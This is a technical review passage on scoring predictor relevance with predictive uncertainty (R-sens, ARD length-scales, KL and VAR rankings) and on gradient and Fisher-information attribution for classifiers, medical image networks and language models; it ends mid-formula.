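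Both describe small changes, and the ranking can reverse for larger ones. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* compares a Gaussian with a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. If the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1, the Cauchy has a scale of 0.5, and both centres move one unit per unit of $x$, R-sens is 1.41 for the Cauchy and 1 for the Gaussian. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is also larger for the Cauchy after a step of 0.5 (0.41 against 0.25), but it is smaller after a step of 2 (2.2 against 4). This counterexample shows that theorems in two earlier papers, which ruled out such reversals, are false.

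### R-sens2 for interactions

To score the interaction of two predictors, Paananen and colleagues replace the first derivatives of the parameters with cross-derivatives:

$$\text{R-sens2}(\mathbf{x}, (x_d, x_e), \alpha) = \sqrt{\alpha\left(\frac{\partial^2\boldsymbol{\lambda}}{\partial x_d\,\partial x_e}\right)^{\!\top}\mathcal{I}(\boldsymbol{\lambda})\left(\frac{\partial^2\boldsymbol{\lambda}}{\partial x_d\,\partial x_e}\right)}.$$

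For a Gaussian with constant spread $s$ and $\alpha = 1$, the score is the absolute cross-derivative of the mean divided by $s$. If the mean is $x_1x_2$, the score is 1 when $s = 1$ and 0.25 when $s = 4$.

Unlike R-sens, this formula is not an exact derivative of the divergence. Its starting point is the fourth derivative, taken twice with respect to each predictor. For a Gaussian with $s = 1$ and subscripts for derivatives of the mean, the fourth derivative is

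$$2m_{de}^2 + m_{dd}\,m_{ee} + 2m_d\,m_{dee} + 2m_e\,m_{dde}.$$

R-sens2 keeps the first term without its factor of 2 and drops the rest. Paananen and colleagues say they prefer the shorter formula mainly because it identified interactions better in their experiments. It also requires less computation and is easier to interpret. In one simulation with 12 predictors, both versions gave similar scores to the three real interactions, but the full derivative gave much higher scores than R-sens2 did to pairs that did not interact.

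The term $m_{dd}\,m_{ee}$ is a likely cause, because it multiplies the curvatures of the two predictors. At the origin, the full derivative is 4 for $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which has no interaction, and 2 for the product $x_1x_2$. R-sens2 correctly gives 0 and 1, respectively. Paananen and colleagues omit the curvature term from the expansion in their supplement because they set part of the expression to zero too early, but software that differentiates the divergence directly would include it.

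Unlike R-sens, R-sens2 has the weakness that its value depends on how the distribution is parametrised. Suppose a Gaussian has a constant mean and a standard deviation of $1 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$. If we parametrise it by its mean and standard deviation, the cross-derivatives are zero and so is R-sens2. If we use the mean and variance, as Paananen and colleagues do, the variance has a cross-derivative of 0.5, and R-sens2 at the origin is 0.35. R-sens at the origin is 0.71 for each predictor under both parametrisations.

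The KL method has no direct counterpart for interactions. Moving both predictors at once and measuring the KL divergence gives the sensitivity in a diagonal direction, which is high even for $x_1 + x_2$, where the predictors don't interact.

### What the model has to provide

R-sens requires a predictive distribution with a known formula, either exact or approximate, and the derivatives of its parameters with respect to the predictors. Automatic differentiation can usually supply these derivatives, and Gaussian processes have them in closed form. The main additional computation is for the predictive variance. With $n$ training cases, a Gaussian process needs on the order of $n$ operations to predict a mean but $n^2$ to predict a variance, or about a thousand versus a million for 1,000 cases. Fitting the model takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, so Paananen and colleagues consider the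 additional computation minor for many models.

An approximate formula can change how uncertainty enters the score. For counts such as hourly bike rentals, Paananen and colleagues model the logarithm of the rate with a Gaussian process that has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ at each point. They then approximate the predictive distribution by a Poisson distribution, which has only one parameter, its average rate $e^{\mu + v/2}$. The score is

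$$\text{R-sens} = \sqrt{e^{\mu + v/2}}\;\left|\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial x_d} + \frac12\frac{\partial v}{\partial x_d}\right|.$$

Suppose $\mu = 0$ with a slope of 1, and $v$ is constant. R-sens is 1 if $v = 0$ and 1.65 if $v = 2$, so in this approximation greater uncertainty about the rate raises the score instead of lowering it. The exact predictive distribution mixes Poisson distributions with different rates and is much wider. At $v = 2$, its R-sens could be at most $1/\sqrt{v} \approx 0.71$, because the count cannot contain more information about $\mu$ than the log rate does. Classifiers also have predictive distributions without a separate parameter for the spread, and need their own treatment.

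The uncertainty estimates also have to be accurate. If a Gaussian model's predicted standard deviation is 1 when it should be 4, a slope of 2 in the mean gives a score of 2 instead of 0.5. Even an error by the same factor everywhere can change the ranking of predictors. If every standard deviation is four times too small, the contribution from the mean is four times too large, but the contribution from the spread is unchanged because it depends only on relative changes in $s$. Predictors that affect the mean then move up relative to those that affect the spread. Paananen and colleagues therefore recommend the method for models with well-calibrated uncertainty, and expect it to be most useful when there are few observations and the parameters are uncertain.

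## Does including uncertainty improve the ranking of predictors?

Researchers have compared R-sens and the earlier KL method with Gaussian process length-scales, which many analysts read as a measure of relevance, and with scores based on point predictions, such as the EAD. The comparison with the EAD tests more directly whether uncertainty helps, because uncertainty is almost the only difference between the EAD and R-sens.

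### Automatic relevance determination

A Gaussian process can have a separate length-scale $\ell_d$ for each predictor:

$$k(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac12\sum_{d=1}^D \frac{(x_d - x_d')^2}{\ell_d^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_f$ sets the overall size of the function's variation. If $\ell_d$ is very long, two cases can differ widely in $x_d$ without this affecting the kernel, so the predictor hardly affects the predictions. Automatic relevance determination (ARD) fits the length-scales to the data and takes $1/\ell_d$ as the relevance of each predictor. Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, traces the idea to David MacKay, who developed it for neural networks and used it to win a 1993 energy-prediction contest with about 150 entrants.

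The fitted length-scales maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed outcomes averaged over all functions in the prior. Its logarithm is

$$\ln p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^\top K_y^{-1}\mathbf{y} \;-\; \tfrac12\ln|K_y| \;-\; \tfrac{N}{2}\ln 2\pi, \qquad K_y = K + \sigma^2 I.$$

The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises flexibility. Suppose two cases differ only in $x_d$ and both have an outcome of 1, with $\sigma_f = 1$ and a noise variance of 0.1. The marginal likelihood is 3.7 times as high with an extremely long length-scale $\ell_d$ as with an extremely short one, because the short one allows a difference that did not occur. If the outcomes are 1 and −1 instead, the marginal likelihood is about 3,700 times as high with the short length-scale as with the long one.

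Cai fitted such a model to 120 simulated cases in which only the first of two predictors affected the outcome, and obtained length-scales of about 1.7 and 140. ARD works well in such cases and needs no computation beyond fitting the model, which helps explain why it remains the default.

The relevance of a useless predictor is small but not zero, so the analyst still has to choose a cutoff. One solution is to add an artificial predictor that is known to be irrelevant and keep only the predictors that score clearly higher. This method would also suit R-sens, which can be above zero for a predictor with no effect. Choosing a cutoff gets harder as the number of predictors grows. In another of Cai's simulations, with 150 cases, the weakest of three relevant predictors scored almost as low as the irrelevant ones once there were 40 predictors.

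### Length-scales and curvature

A length-scale describes how quickly a function bends, not how much it changes the prediction. With a single predictor, functions drawn from the prior have a typical slope of $\sigma_f/\ell$ and a typical second derivative of $\sqrt3\,\sigma_f/\ell^2$. Multiplying both $\sigma_f$ and $\ell$ by 10 leaves the typical slope unchanged but divides the typical second derivative by 10. A steep straight line therefore fits best with a very long length-scale and a large $\sigma_f$, whereas a small wiggle needs a short length-scale. The ratio of the typical second derivative to the typical slope is $\sqrt3/\ell$, so ARD comes closer to measuring nonlinearity than importance.

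The data also determine individual length-scales poorly. Cai cites a theorem for the exponential kernel, which is related to the one above, showing that data from a bounded region determine the ratio of the signal variance to the length-scale but not either one separately, however densely the region is sampled. Two fits can therefore make nearly the same predictions with visibly different length-scales, although the ranking of the predictors is often more stable than the length-scales themselves.

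### Eight equally relevant predictors

Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes*, designed an example to expose the preference for nonlinear effects. The outcome is a sum of eight sine functions plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3:

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{8} A_j\sin(\phi_j x_j) + \varepsilon.$$

The frequencies $\phi_j$ are evenly spaced from $\pi/10$, which gives almost a straight line between −1 and 1, to $\pi$, which gives a full wave. The amplitudes $A_j$ give every term a variance of 1, so all eight predictors are equally relevant in terms of squared error. Even so, ARD rated the nearly linear predictors far below the others.

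Paananen, Piironen and colleagues used this example to test the KL method and a second new method, VAR. VAR uses a normal approximation to estimate how a predictor varies when the others are fixed, then computes the variance of the mean prediction over that range. It resembles the numerator of the total Sobol' index and does not include predictive uncertainty. They fitted a Gaussian process to 300 cases and repeated this with 200 simulated datasets.

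With predictors spread uniformly between −1 and 1, ARD gave half of them a relevance close to zero. KL and VAR also favoured the nonlinear predictors, but less strongly. With normally distributed predictors, KL and VAR rated all eight almost equally. Adding 42 irrelevant predictors produced a similar pattern.

The distribution of the predictors mattered because it changes the EADs of the true functions. With uniform predictors, the EAD is 1.72 for the most linear effect and 2.83 for the most nonlinear one, the full wave, although both effects have a variance of 1. With the normal distribution used in the test, which has a standard deviation of 0.4, the EADs are much closer, at 2.50 and 2.97. Any score based on local slopes would therefore have favoured the full wave in the uniform case, with or without uncertainty.

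Derivative scores can still overstate a predictor's contribution when the prediction varies rapidly with it, though less than length-scales do. Cai's claim that an average squared derivative avoids this problem is therefore too strong. The uniform case is a counterexample, and the tiny, fast ripple in the second section also had a higher EAD than a predictor that accounted for almost all of the variance.

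### Real data with unknown relevance

Nobody knows the true relevance of the predictors in real data, so Paananen, Piironen and colleagues tested how useful the rankings were for prediction. They fitted a Gaussian process with all predictors, ranked the predictors, and then refitted the model with only the top one, the top two and so on. They scored each smaller model by its mean log predictive density on held-out cases, which is the average logarithm of the density the model assigned to the actual outcomes. The score is higher when predictions are accurate and their uncertainty is well judged.

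| Dataset | Predictors | Training cases | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 7 | 80 | 103 |
| Boston housing | 13 | 300 | 506 |
| Automobile | 38 | 150 | 193 |
| Crime | 102 | 400 | 1,992 |
| Pima Indians (yes/no outcome) | 8 | 300 | 392 |

Over 50 random splits of each dataset, both KL and VAR produced better small models than ARD. The advantage was clearest for the first three or four predictors on the four datasets with numeric outcomes, and for the first one to three on the Pima data. On the numeric datasets, KL and VAR were never worse than ARD when more predictors were added. This is probably because ARD ranks strongly nonlinear predictors first, even if a more linear one would predict better.

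The KL and VAR rankings also varied less between splits than the ARD rankings. On the housing data, KL and VAR usually ranked the same predictor first, while ARD ranked each of three others first almost equally often. This greater consistency also explains some of the improvement on the concrete data. All three methods added the same two predictors last, but the order of those two varied more with ARD.

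These results are good evidence against using length-scales to rank predictors. Cai, who was not involved in the study, likewise recommends a sensitivity-based measure for comparing linear and nonlinear effects. But the results provide little evidence on whether including uncertainty helps, because VAR, which does not use the predictive variance, also beat ARD. The study did not include the EAD, which would have been the natural comparison for the KL method.

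Projection, an alternative that Piironen and Vehtari proposed, searches for a smaller model whose predictions stay as close as possible, in KL divergence, to those of the full model. In the sine example, leaving out any one of the eight predictors caused about the same projection error, as it should. Projection takes more computation than the other methods, with a search requiring on the order of $D^2n^3$ operations for $D$ predictors and $n$ cases, compared with $Dn^3$ for KL and $Dn^2$ for VAR. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues accept that it could give even better results than their own methods.

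### A simulation with a known ranking

Paananen and colleagues compared R-sens with the EAD on simulated data with 200 cases and ten predictors. The outcome was a sum of ten effects of the same shape, with strengths from 1 to 10, so the correct ranking was known. They tried six shapes and repeated each experiment 500 times.

They did not fit a model. In the "accurate" version, the mean prediction was the true function, and the predictive variance grew quadratically with distance from the centre of the data. In the "biased" version, they multiplied each effect by

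$$1 + |b_i|\,|x_i|^3, \qquad b_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 0.02^2).$$

With $b_i = 0.02$, this raises an effect by 2% at $x_i = 1$ but makes it 3.5 times as large at $x_i = 5$. The predictors followed a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, so about 3 of 200 values lie beyond ±5.

The table shows ranking errors relative to R-sens. A positive number means that R-sens ranked the predictors better. The last column comes from a repetition with normally distributed predictors.

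| Shape of the effects | EAD, accurate model | EAD, biased model | VAR, biased model | EAD, biased model, normal predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.0 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| $x^3$ | 2.0 | 1.4 | −4.4 | 0.2 |
| $x + \cos(3x)$ | −0.1 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| $\sin(3x)$ | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| $x\exp(-x)$ | 0.6 | 0.2 | −2.7 | 0.5 |
| $\exp(-x^2)$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These numbers are consistent with differences in rank error summed over the ten predictors, although Paananen and colleagues describe them as differences in the average. They can't be averages, because even a completely reversed ranking has an average error of 5, and some methods trail R-sens by more than 20. The sum can reach 50, and swapping two neighbours in a correct ranking adds 2 to it. If the numbers are sums, the EAD's disadvantage of 1.4 to 2.6 with biased models is roughly one extra swap per ranking. The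 published results give only differences from R-sens, so they don't show how accurate R-sens was.

A single extreme case can cause such a swap. For the straight-line shape with $b_i = 0.02$, the biased slope at $x_i = 10$ is 81 times the true slope. If the other 199 slopes are right, this one case raises the predictor's EAD by 40%, enough to give a predictor of strength 5 the same EAD as one of strength 7. If the predictive standard deviation is ten times as large at this case as at the others, the case raises the part of R-sens that comes from the slope by only about 4%. Normally distributed predictors rarely have values beyond 3, where the bias is much smaller, so the two methods perform almost equally for them. The differences were also small when the predictors were drawn from a mixture of two normal distributions, or from a normal distribution with all correlations equal to 0.8.

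R-sens also beat the EAD on $x^3$ with the accurate model, which had no error to discount. The slope of $x^3$ is $3x^2$, so a few extreme values dominate the EAD, and which predictors have them is random. Giving less weight to the edges of the data reduces this noise whether or not the model is uncertain there. A median of the absolute slopes might give some of the same benefit without a predictive distribution, but the study did not test this.

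### Methods that beat R-sens

VAR clearly beat R-sens in two of the biased settings with heavy-tailed predictors, by 4.4 on $x^3$ and 2.7 on $x\exp(-x)$. With the accurate model, VAR beat R-sens by 4.6 on $x\exp(-x)$, and a score based on partial dependence beat R-sens by 16.5. R-sens likely did worse on this shape because the slope, $(1-x)\exp(-x)$, is about 240,000 at $x = -10$, and about two of the 2,000 simulated values in each repetition would be below $-10$. The predictive standard deviation grows only about linearly with distance, far too slowly to offset an exponential slope.

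Other methods also had small leads when the predictors were not heavy-tailed. When the predictors followed the mixture of two normal distributions and had biased straight-line effects, partial dependence led by 0.8, VAR by 0.7 and Gelman and Pardoe's average predictive comparisons by 0.6. With correlated predictors and the same type of effects, partial dependence led by 0.4.

The AED did poorly on shapes whose positive and negative slopes cancel, trailing R-sens by about 20 on $\sin(3x)$ and $\exp(-x^2)$. Shapley values, the scores behind SHAP, trailed R-sens by up to 23.4 with biased models. Paananen and colleagues gave each method roughly the same amount of computation, which left the Shapley estimate only two predictions per case and predictor. More computation might have improved it.

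### Interactions

Including uncertainty helped less with ranking interactions and sometimes made the ranking worse. Paananen and colleagues simulated 12 predictors, eight of which had effects of their own, and three equally strong interactions of the form $x_dx_e$. In one interacting pair neither predictor had an effect of its own, in another only one did, and in the third both did. They fitted Gaussian processes to between 50 and 300 cases and averaged the results over 50 simulations.

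R-sens2 and the EAH, its counterpart without uncertainty, gave almost the same scores to the three real interactions, and with enough data both rated them as equally strong. The H-statistic, which measures an interaction relative to the pair's total effect, gave too much weight to the pair whose variables had no separate effects, even with more data.

With few cases, R-sens2 gave higher scores than the EAH to pairs that did not interact. A very small example shows how this can happen. Take a Gaussian process with two predictors, both length-scales equal to 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, and suppose its only observation is an outcome of 0 at the origin. The mean prediction is 0 everywhere, so the EAH is 0. But the predictive variance is

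$$1.1 - \frac{\exp(-x_1^2 - x_2^2)}{1.1},$$

and its cross-derivative at (0.5, 0.5) is −0.55. R-sens2 is therefore 0.71 at that point. The width of the prediction does depend jointly on the two predictors, but only because of where the observation lies. An analyst looking for interactions in the outcome would be misled.

Paananen and colleagues then used two real datasets: the concrete data and 1,339 hourly counts of bike rentals from two Februaries, with six predictors and 500 of the counts used for training. In each of 50 splits, they used a full model to rank the interactions, then refitted simpler models with only the strongest few. On the bike data, three interactions were enough to match the full model. R-sens2 and the EAH identified equally good interactions, which were better on average than those from the other methods. On the concrete data, even five interactions did not match the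 full model, and no method stood out except the H-statistic, which was clearly worse.

They also repeated the rankings on 100 bootstrap samples, which are datasets drawn with replacement from the original cases, and used entropy to measure how much the rankings varied. Lower entropy means more stable rankings.

| Dataset | R-sens2 | EAH | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1.86 | 1.80 | 1.90 to 2.26 |
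| Bike rentals | 1.61 | 1.63 | 2.16 to 2.61 |

The advantage over the other methods thus seems to come from using absolute cross-derivatives, as both R-sens2 and the EAH do. Paananen and colleagues conclude that their methods were as good as or better than earlier derivative-based ones in every case they tested. The higher scores for absent interactions in small samples are an exception, and the researchers expect their methods to be most useful in such samples.

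For individual predictors, they ran no new tests on real data and relied on the earlier study of the KL method, so neither study compares R-sens with the EAD for ranking individual predictors on real data.

### Errors where the model is confident

The simulated bias and the stated uncertainty both grew towards the edges of the data, which suits the weighting in R-sens. This is a fair test of whether the weighting works as intended, and a Gaussian process often has its largest errors far from the data. But a model can also be wrong where its stated uncertainty is low, for example because its kernel is too smooth to follow a sharp change in the middle of the data.

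Suppose half the cases lie in a central region with a predictive standard deviation of 1, and half lie in an outer region with a standard deviation of 4. Predictor A has a true slope of 2 everywhere and predictor B has a true slope of 1.5 everywhere, so A should rank first. The model estimates A's slope correctly but estimates B's slope at twice its true value in one of the regions.

| | EAD | R-sens |
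|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Predictor B, error in the outer region | 2.25 | 1.13 |
| Predictor B, error in the central region | 2.25 | 1.69 |

The EAD ranks B first in both cases. R-sens corrects the ranking if the error is in the outer region, but if the error is in the central region, it puts B further ahead than the EAD does.

Weighting by uncertainty does not correct the ranking if the model is overconfident. If its predictive standard deviation is 1 in the outer region too, R-sens equals the EAD and ranks B first regardless of where the error is. If the standard deviation there is 0.5 and the error is in that region, R-sens is 3 for A and 3.75 for B, so the ranking is worse than with no weighting.

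The fitting step that ARD depends on can also make Gaussian processes overconfident. Cai reports that maximising the marginal likelihood can overfit, driving length-scales to extreme values that worsen predictions, especially with many predictors and few cases. In the first section's example of a single observation at $x = 0$, the variance of the function at $x = 3$ is almost 1 with a length-scale of 1, but only 0.17 with a length-scale of 10. If the true length-scale is 1, a model fitted with 10 has far too small a variance at $x = 3$, and R-sens gives the slope there too much weight.

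Checking calibration only on average can miss this problem. Suppose 95% intervals contain 97% of held-out outcomes in the centre of the data but only 77% at the edges. If a tenth of the cases lie at the edges, overall coverage is still 95%. An analyst using R-sens should therefore check coverage separately at the edges, where the weighting is supposed to correct the ranking.

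## What changes for classifiers and language models?

A classifier returns one probability per class, and a language model returns one for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities also determine the spread of the outcome. For example, a yes/no outcome with probability $p$ of "yes" has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

### Three derivatives of one classifier

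Take a binary classifier with one predictor and logit $z = 2x$, so that $p = 1/(1 + e^{-2x})$. An analyst could differentiate the logit, the probability or, as R-sens does, the whole distribution of the outcome. For yes/no outcomes, the Fisher information about $p$ is $1/p(1-p)$, and the formula of Paananen and colleagues becomes

$$\text{R-sens} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\left|\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}\right| = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|.$$

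Multiplying the two right-hand expressions together shows that R-sens is the geometric mean of the other two derivatives, ignoring their signs.

| | $x = 0$ | $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.5 | 0.982 |
| Derivative of the logit | 2 | 2 |
| Derivative of the probability | 0.5 | 0.035 |
| R-sens | 1 | 0.27 |

The logit's derivative stays the same, while the probability's derivative falls as the probability approaches 1. Raising $x$ by 0.1 for 1,000 people would increase the predicted number of positive outcomes by about 50 if they started at $x = 0$, but by only about 3 if they started at $x = 2$.

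R-sens is highest here at $p = 0.5$, where the outcome is least certain, whereas for a Gaussian whose mean has a constant slope, it is lowest where the prediction is most uncertain. In both cases, R-sens is the slope of the mean divided by the standard deviation, but here the slope shrinks faster than the standard deviation as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

In a logistic regression with known coefficients, all three derivatives rank the predictors of a given case in the same order, because the factor that depends on $p$ is the same for every predictor. Averages over many cases can rank the predictors differently if the logit is nonlinear. Suppose half the cases have $p = 0.5$ and half have $p = 0.98$. Predictor A has a logit slope of 2 in the first half and 0 in the second, while predictor B has slopes of 1 and 3. The average logit derivative ranks B first, by 2 to 1. The average derivative of the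 probability ranks A first, by 0.25 to 0.15, and so does R-sens, by 0.50 to 0.46.

### Uncertainty about the probability

A Bayesian classifier averages its predicted probability over the posterior, and R-sens uses only that average. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore affect the score only by changing the average.

Suppose two models are equally plausible, one with logit $2x$ and the other with logit $-2x$. At $x = 0$ both predict 0.5. At $x = 2$ one predicts 0.98 and the other 0.02. Their average prediction is 0.5 at every $x$, so R-sens is zero everywhere, even though the models agree at $x = 0$ and almost completely disagree at $x = 2$. In the earlier linear regression, the same kind of uncertainty about a coefficient widened the predictive distribution and made the score positive.

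More uncertainty can also raise R-sens. For classification with a Gaussian process, Paananen and colleagues use the approximation $p = \Phi(m/\sqrt{1+v})$, where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of an underlying function and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose $m$ has a slope of 1 in $x$ and $v$ does not depend on $x$. At $m = 0$, raising $v$ from 0 to 3 halves R-sens from 0.80 to 0.40. At $m = 3$, the same change raises R-sens from 0.12 to 0.26, because the averaged probability $p$ drops from 0.999 to 0.93, where it changes faster with $x$.

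An ordinary neural network has a single set of weights and no posterior over them. Its probabilities describe how uncertain the outcome is if those weights are right, so their derivatives do not account for uncertainty about the weights. To include that uncertainty, an analyst would first have to average the probabilities of several networks. None of the methods in the rest of this section does this.

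### The arbitrary part of a logit

Softmax is the function that converts a classifier's $C$ logits to probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}.$$

Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that this amount can be any function $g(\mathbf{x})$ of the input. The derivative of every logit then changes by $\partial g/\partial x_d$, which can take any value. For example, the logit pairs $(2x, 0)$, $(x, -x)$ and $(102x, 100x)$ all give the probabilities of the classifier above, but the derivatives of their first logits are 2, 1 and 102 respectively. The single logit $z = 2x$ avoids the problem because it is the difference between the two logits in each pair.

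In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated the effect on VGG19, a photograph classifier. They summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The network's predictions and the GradCAM maps computed from its probabilities stayed exactly the same, but the maps computed from its logits highlighted the top left corner whether the class was a football or a maze. Further training would not remove the alteration, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas add that it could also arise by accident.

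Yet logit gradients of ordinary networks often highlight the right object, and Srinivas and Fleuret suggest why. The logits can also serve as a model of the images, in which $e^{z_c}$ is proportional to the probability density of images of class $c$. The gradient of $z_c$ then shows which changes would make the image more typical of class $c$, and it looks sensible if this implicit model resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained networks on small photographs with an added term that improves the resemblance. The gradient maps improved, and they got worse when the resemblance was reduced. In the main experiment, the added term lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

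If this explanation is right, the logit map for a photograph of a dog shows both what makes the photograph look like a typical dog picture and what separates dogs from other classes. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that deletion tests measure the fall in probability or accuracy instead of the fall in the logit.

### Which output to differentiate

The derivative of a log-probability does not have this arbitrary part:

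$$\frac{\partial \ln p_c}{\partial x_d} = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_d} - \sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_d}.$$

*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) shows that the derivative of class $c$'s log-probability is the derivative of its logit minus the probability-weighted average derivative of all the logits. A shift $g$ shared by all the logit derivatives adds the same amount to both terms and cancels. Multiplying by $p_c$ gives the derivative of the probability, so the shift cancels there too. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows that the GradCAM map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the logit map of its class and those of the other classes, so a region that raises all logits equally does not appear in it.

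Both derivatives shrink when the network is confident. In the binary example at $x = 2$, they are 0.036 and 0.035. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but accept that logits may suit GradCAM better because its gradients can vanish with probabilities. They prefer probabilities for integrated gradients because the path also passes through less confident predictions.

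Experiments do not clearly support this advice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports nearly the opposite, finding that GradCAM and related methods do better on probabilities and integration-based methods do better on logits. Logits are still the more common choice in research on explanations, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which itself uses log-probabilities.

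The log-odds of a class against all the others combined avoid both problems:

$$\ln\frac{p_c}{1 - p_c} = z_c - \ln\sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}.$$

In the log-odds, a shift shared by all the logits cancels, and the derivative need not shrink as $p_c$ approaches 1. In the example, the derivative is 2 at every $x$ for all three pairs of logits. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes a similar case for log-odds in a related problem, tracing a language model's answer to its training documents. In that problem, the gradient of the usual loss shrinks in proportion to $1 - p_c$, which can make it hard to find the documents that led to a confident answer. For a question about a single class, the log-odds seem the safest choice.

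### Fisher information for several classes

For a question about the whole distribution, R-sens combines the derivatives of all the log-probabilities:

$$\text{R-sens}^2 = \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c\left(\frac{\partial \ln p_c}{\partial x_d}\right)^2 = \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_d} - \sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_d}\right)^2.$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the logit slopes, with each class weighted by its probability. Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and logit slopes of 2, 0 and −1. The average slope is 0.8, the variance is 1.56 and R-sens is 1.25. Adding 100 to every slope raises the average to 100.8 but leaves the variance and R-sens unchanged. With two classes and slopes of 2 and 0, the variance is $4p(1-p)$, which agrees with the binary formula.

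The earlier matrix for moving several predictors together is the Fisher information matrix of the input. If $\mathbf{g}_c$ is the vector of derivatives of $\ln p_c$ with respect to all $D$ predictors, the matrix for a classifier is

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c\,\mathbf{g}_c\,\mathbf{g}_c^{\top}.$$

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue* (Shen, 2019) uses this matrix to make classifiers harder to fool. A large eigenvalue means a tiny change in the image can greatly alter the prediction, so the method penalises the sum of the eigenvalues during training. *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (Martin and Elster, 2019) detects manipulated images with a different matrix, obtained by differentiating with respect to the network's weights.

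For a greyscale X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, $F$ has about 1.1 trillion entries. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, obtain its eigenvectors without building it:

1. Compute the gradient $\mathbf{g}_c$ for each class, which takes one backward pass per class.
2. Multiply each gradient by $\sqrt{p_c}$ and make the results the columns of a matrix $G$, so that $F = GG^\top$.
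3. Compute the small matrix $K = G^\top G$, which has only $C \times C$ entries and the same non-zero eigenvalues as $F$.
4. Convert each eigenvector $\mathbf{v}$ of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda > 0$ into an eigenvector $G\mathbf{v}/\sqrt{\lambda}$ of $F$.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the weighted gradients $p_c\,\mathbf{g}_c$ sum to zero and the Fisher matrix has at most $C - 1$ non-zero eigenvalues. With two classes, the only direction left is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. The Fisher matrix then ranks pixels exactly as that gradient does, and adds only the overall factor $p(1-p)$.

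### Tests on medical images

Sengupta and Anastasio split an image into a sensitive part, which is its projection onto the leading eigenvectors, and a complement, which is the remainder. They applied the method to VGG16 and ResNet18 on three tasks: detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, telling a healthy retina from two kinds of disease, and finding a faint artificial spot in simulated brain scans. With a smaller network, the sensitive part of the brain scans was concentrated around the spot. On the X-rays, VGG16 and ResNet18 were about equally accurate, but the sensitive part followed the borders of the heart more closely for VGG16.

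They then replaced between 1% and 3% of the pixels with noise. In one version they chose the pixels with the largest values in the sensitive part, and in the other they chose the pixels with the smallest values in the complement. They divided the network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) in the second version by its score in the first. Their ratio was higher than those of six other methods, including GradCAM, on every task and network.

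This result is weaker evidence for the Fisher matrix than it looks. The X-ray and brain-scan tasks have two classes, so the sensitive part is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by a single number for each image. Ranking pixels by it is the same as using a plain saliency map, which was not among the six alternatives. The methods also chose unimportant pixels differently. The complement lacks only one or two directions out of at least 65,536, so it is probably almost identical to the image, and its smallest values are mostly dark pixels. The other methods chose the pixels with the lowest scores on their maps.

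In another test, Sengupta and Anastasio altered each image slightly in the direction that most increased the network's error. For the X-rays and retinal images, the correlation between the sensitive parts before and after the alteration was close to zero, lower than for any other method. Ghorbani and colleagues treated such changes as a weakness of saliency maps. Sengupta and Anastasio interpret them as sensitivity to the alteration, but warn that they are not evidence of a faithful explanation. They also stress that the method is local, so the rest of the image can contain medically important tissue, and that showing that the sensitive part matches the disease would require comparing it with experts' markings.

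### Nudging a word

A word cannot change by a tiny amount, but a language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers that can. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, measure how strongly such a change affects the prediction of the next token. The model turns the embeddings $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_T$ into a final vector $\mathbf{y}$, the hidden state. It multiplies $\mathbf{y}$ by a matrix $W$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, to get the logits. The Jacobian $J_t = \partial\mathbf{y}/\partial\mathbf{x}_t$ contains the derivatives of every number in $\mathbf{y}$ with respect to every number in the $t$-th embedding. For a chosen direction $\mathbf{v}$, the influence of token $t$ is

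$$\left\|\mathbf{v}^\top J_t\right\|.$$

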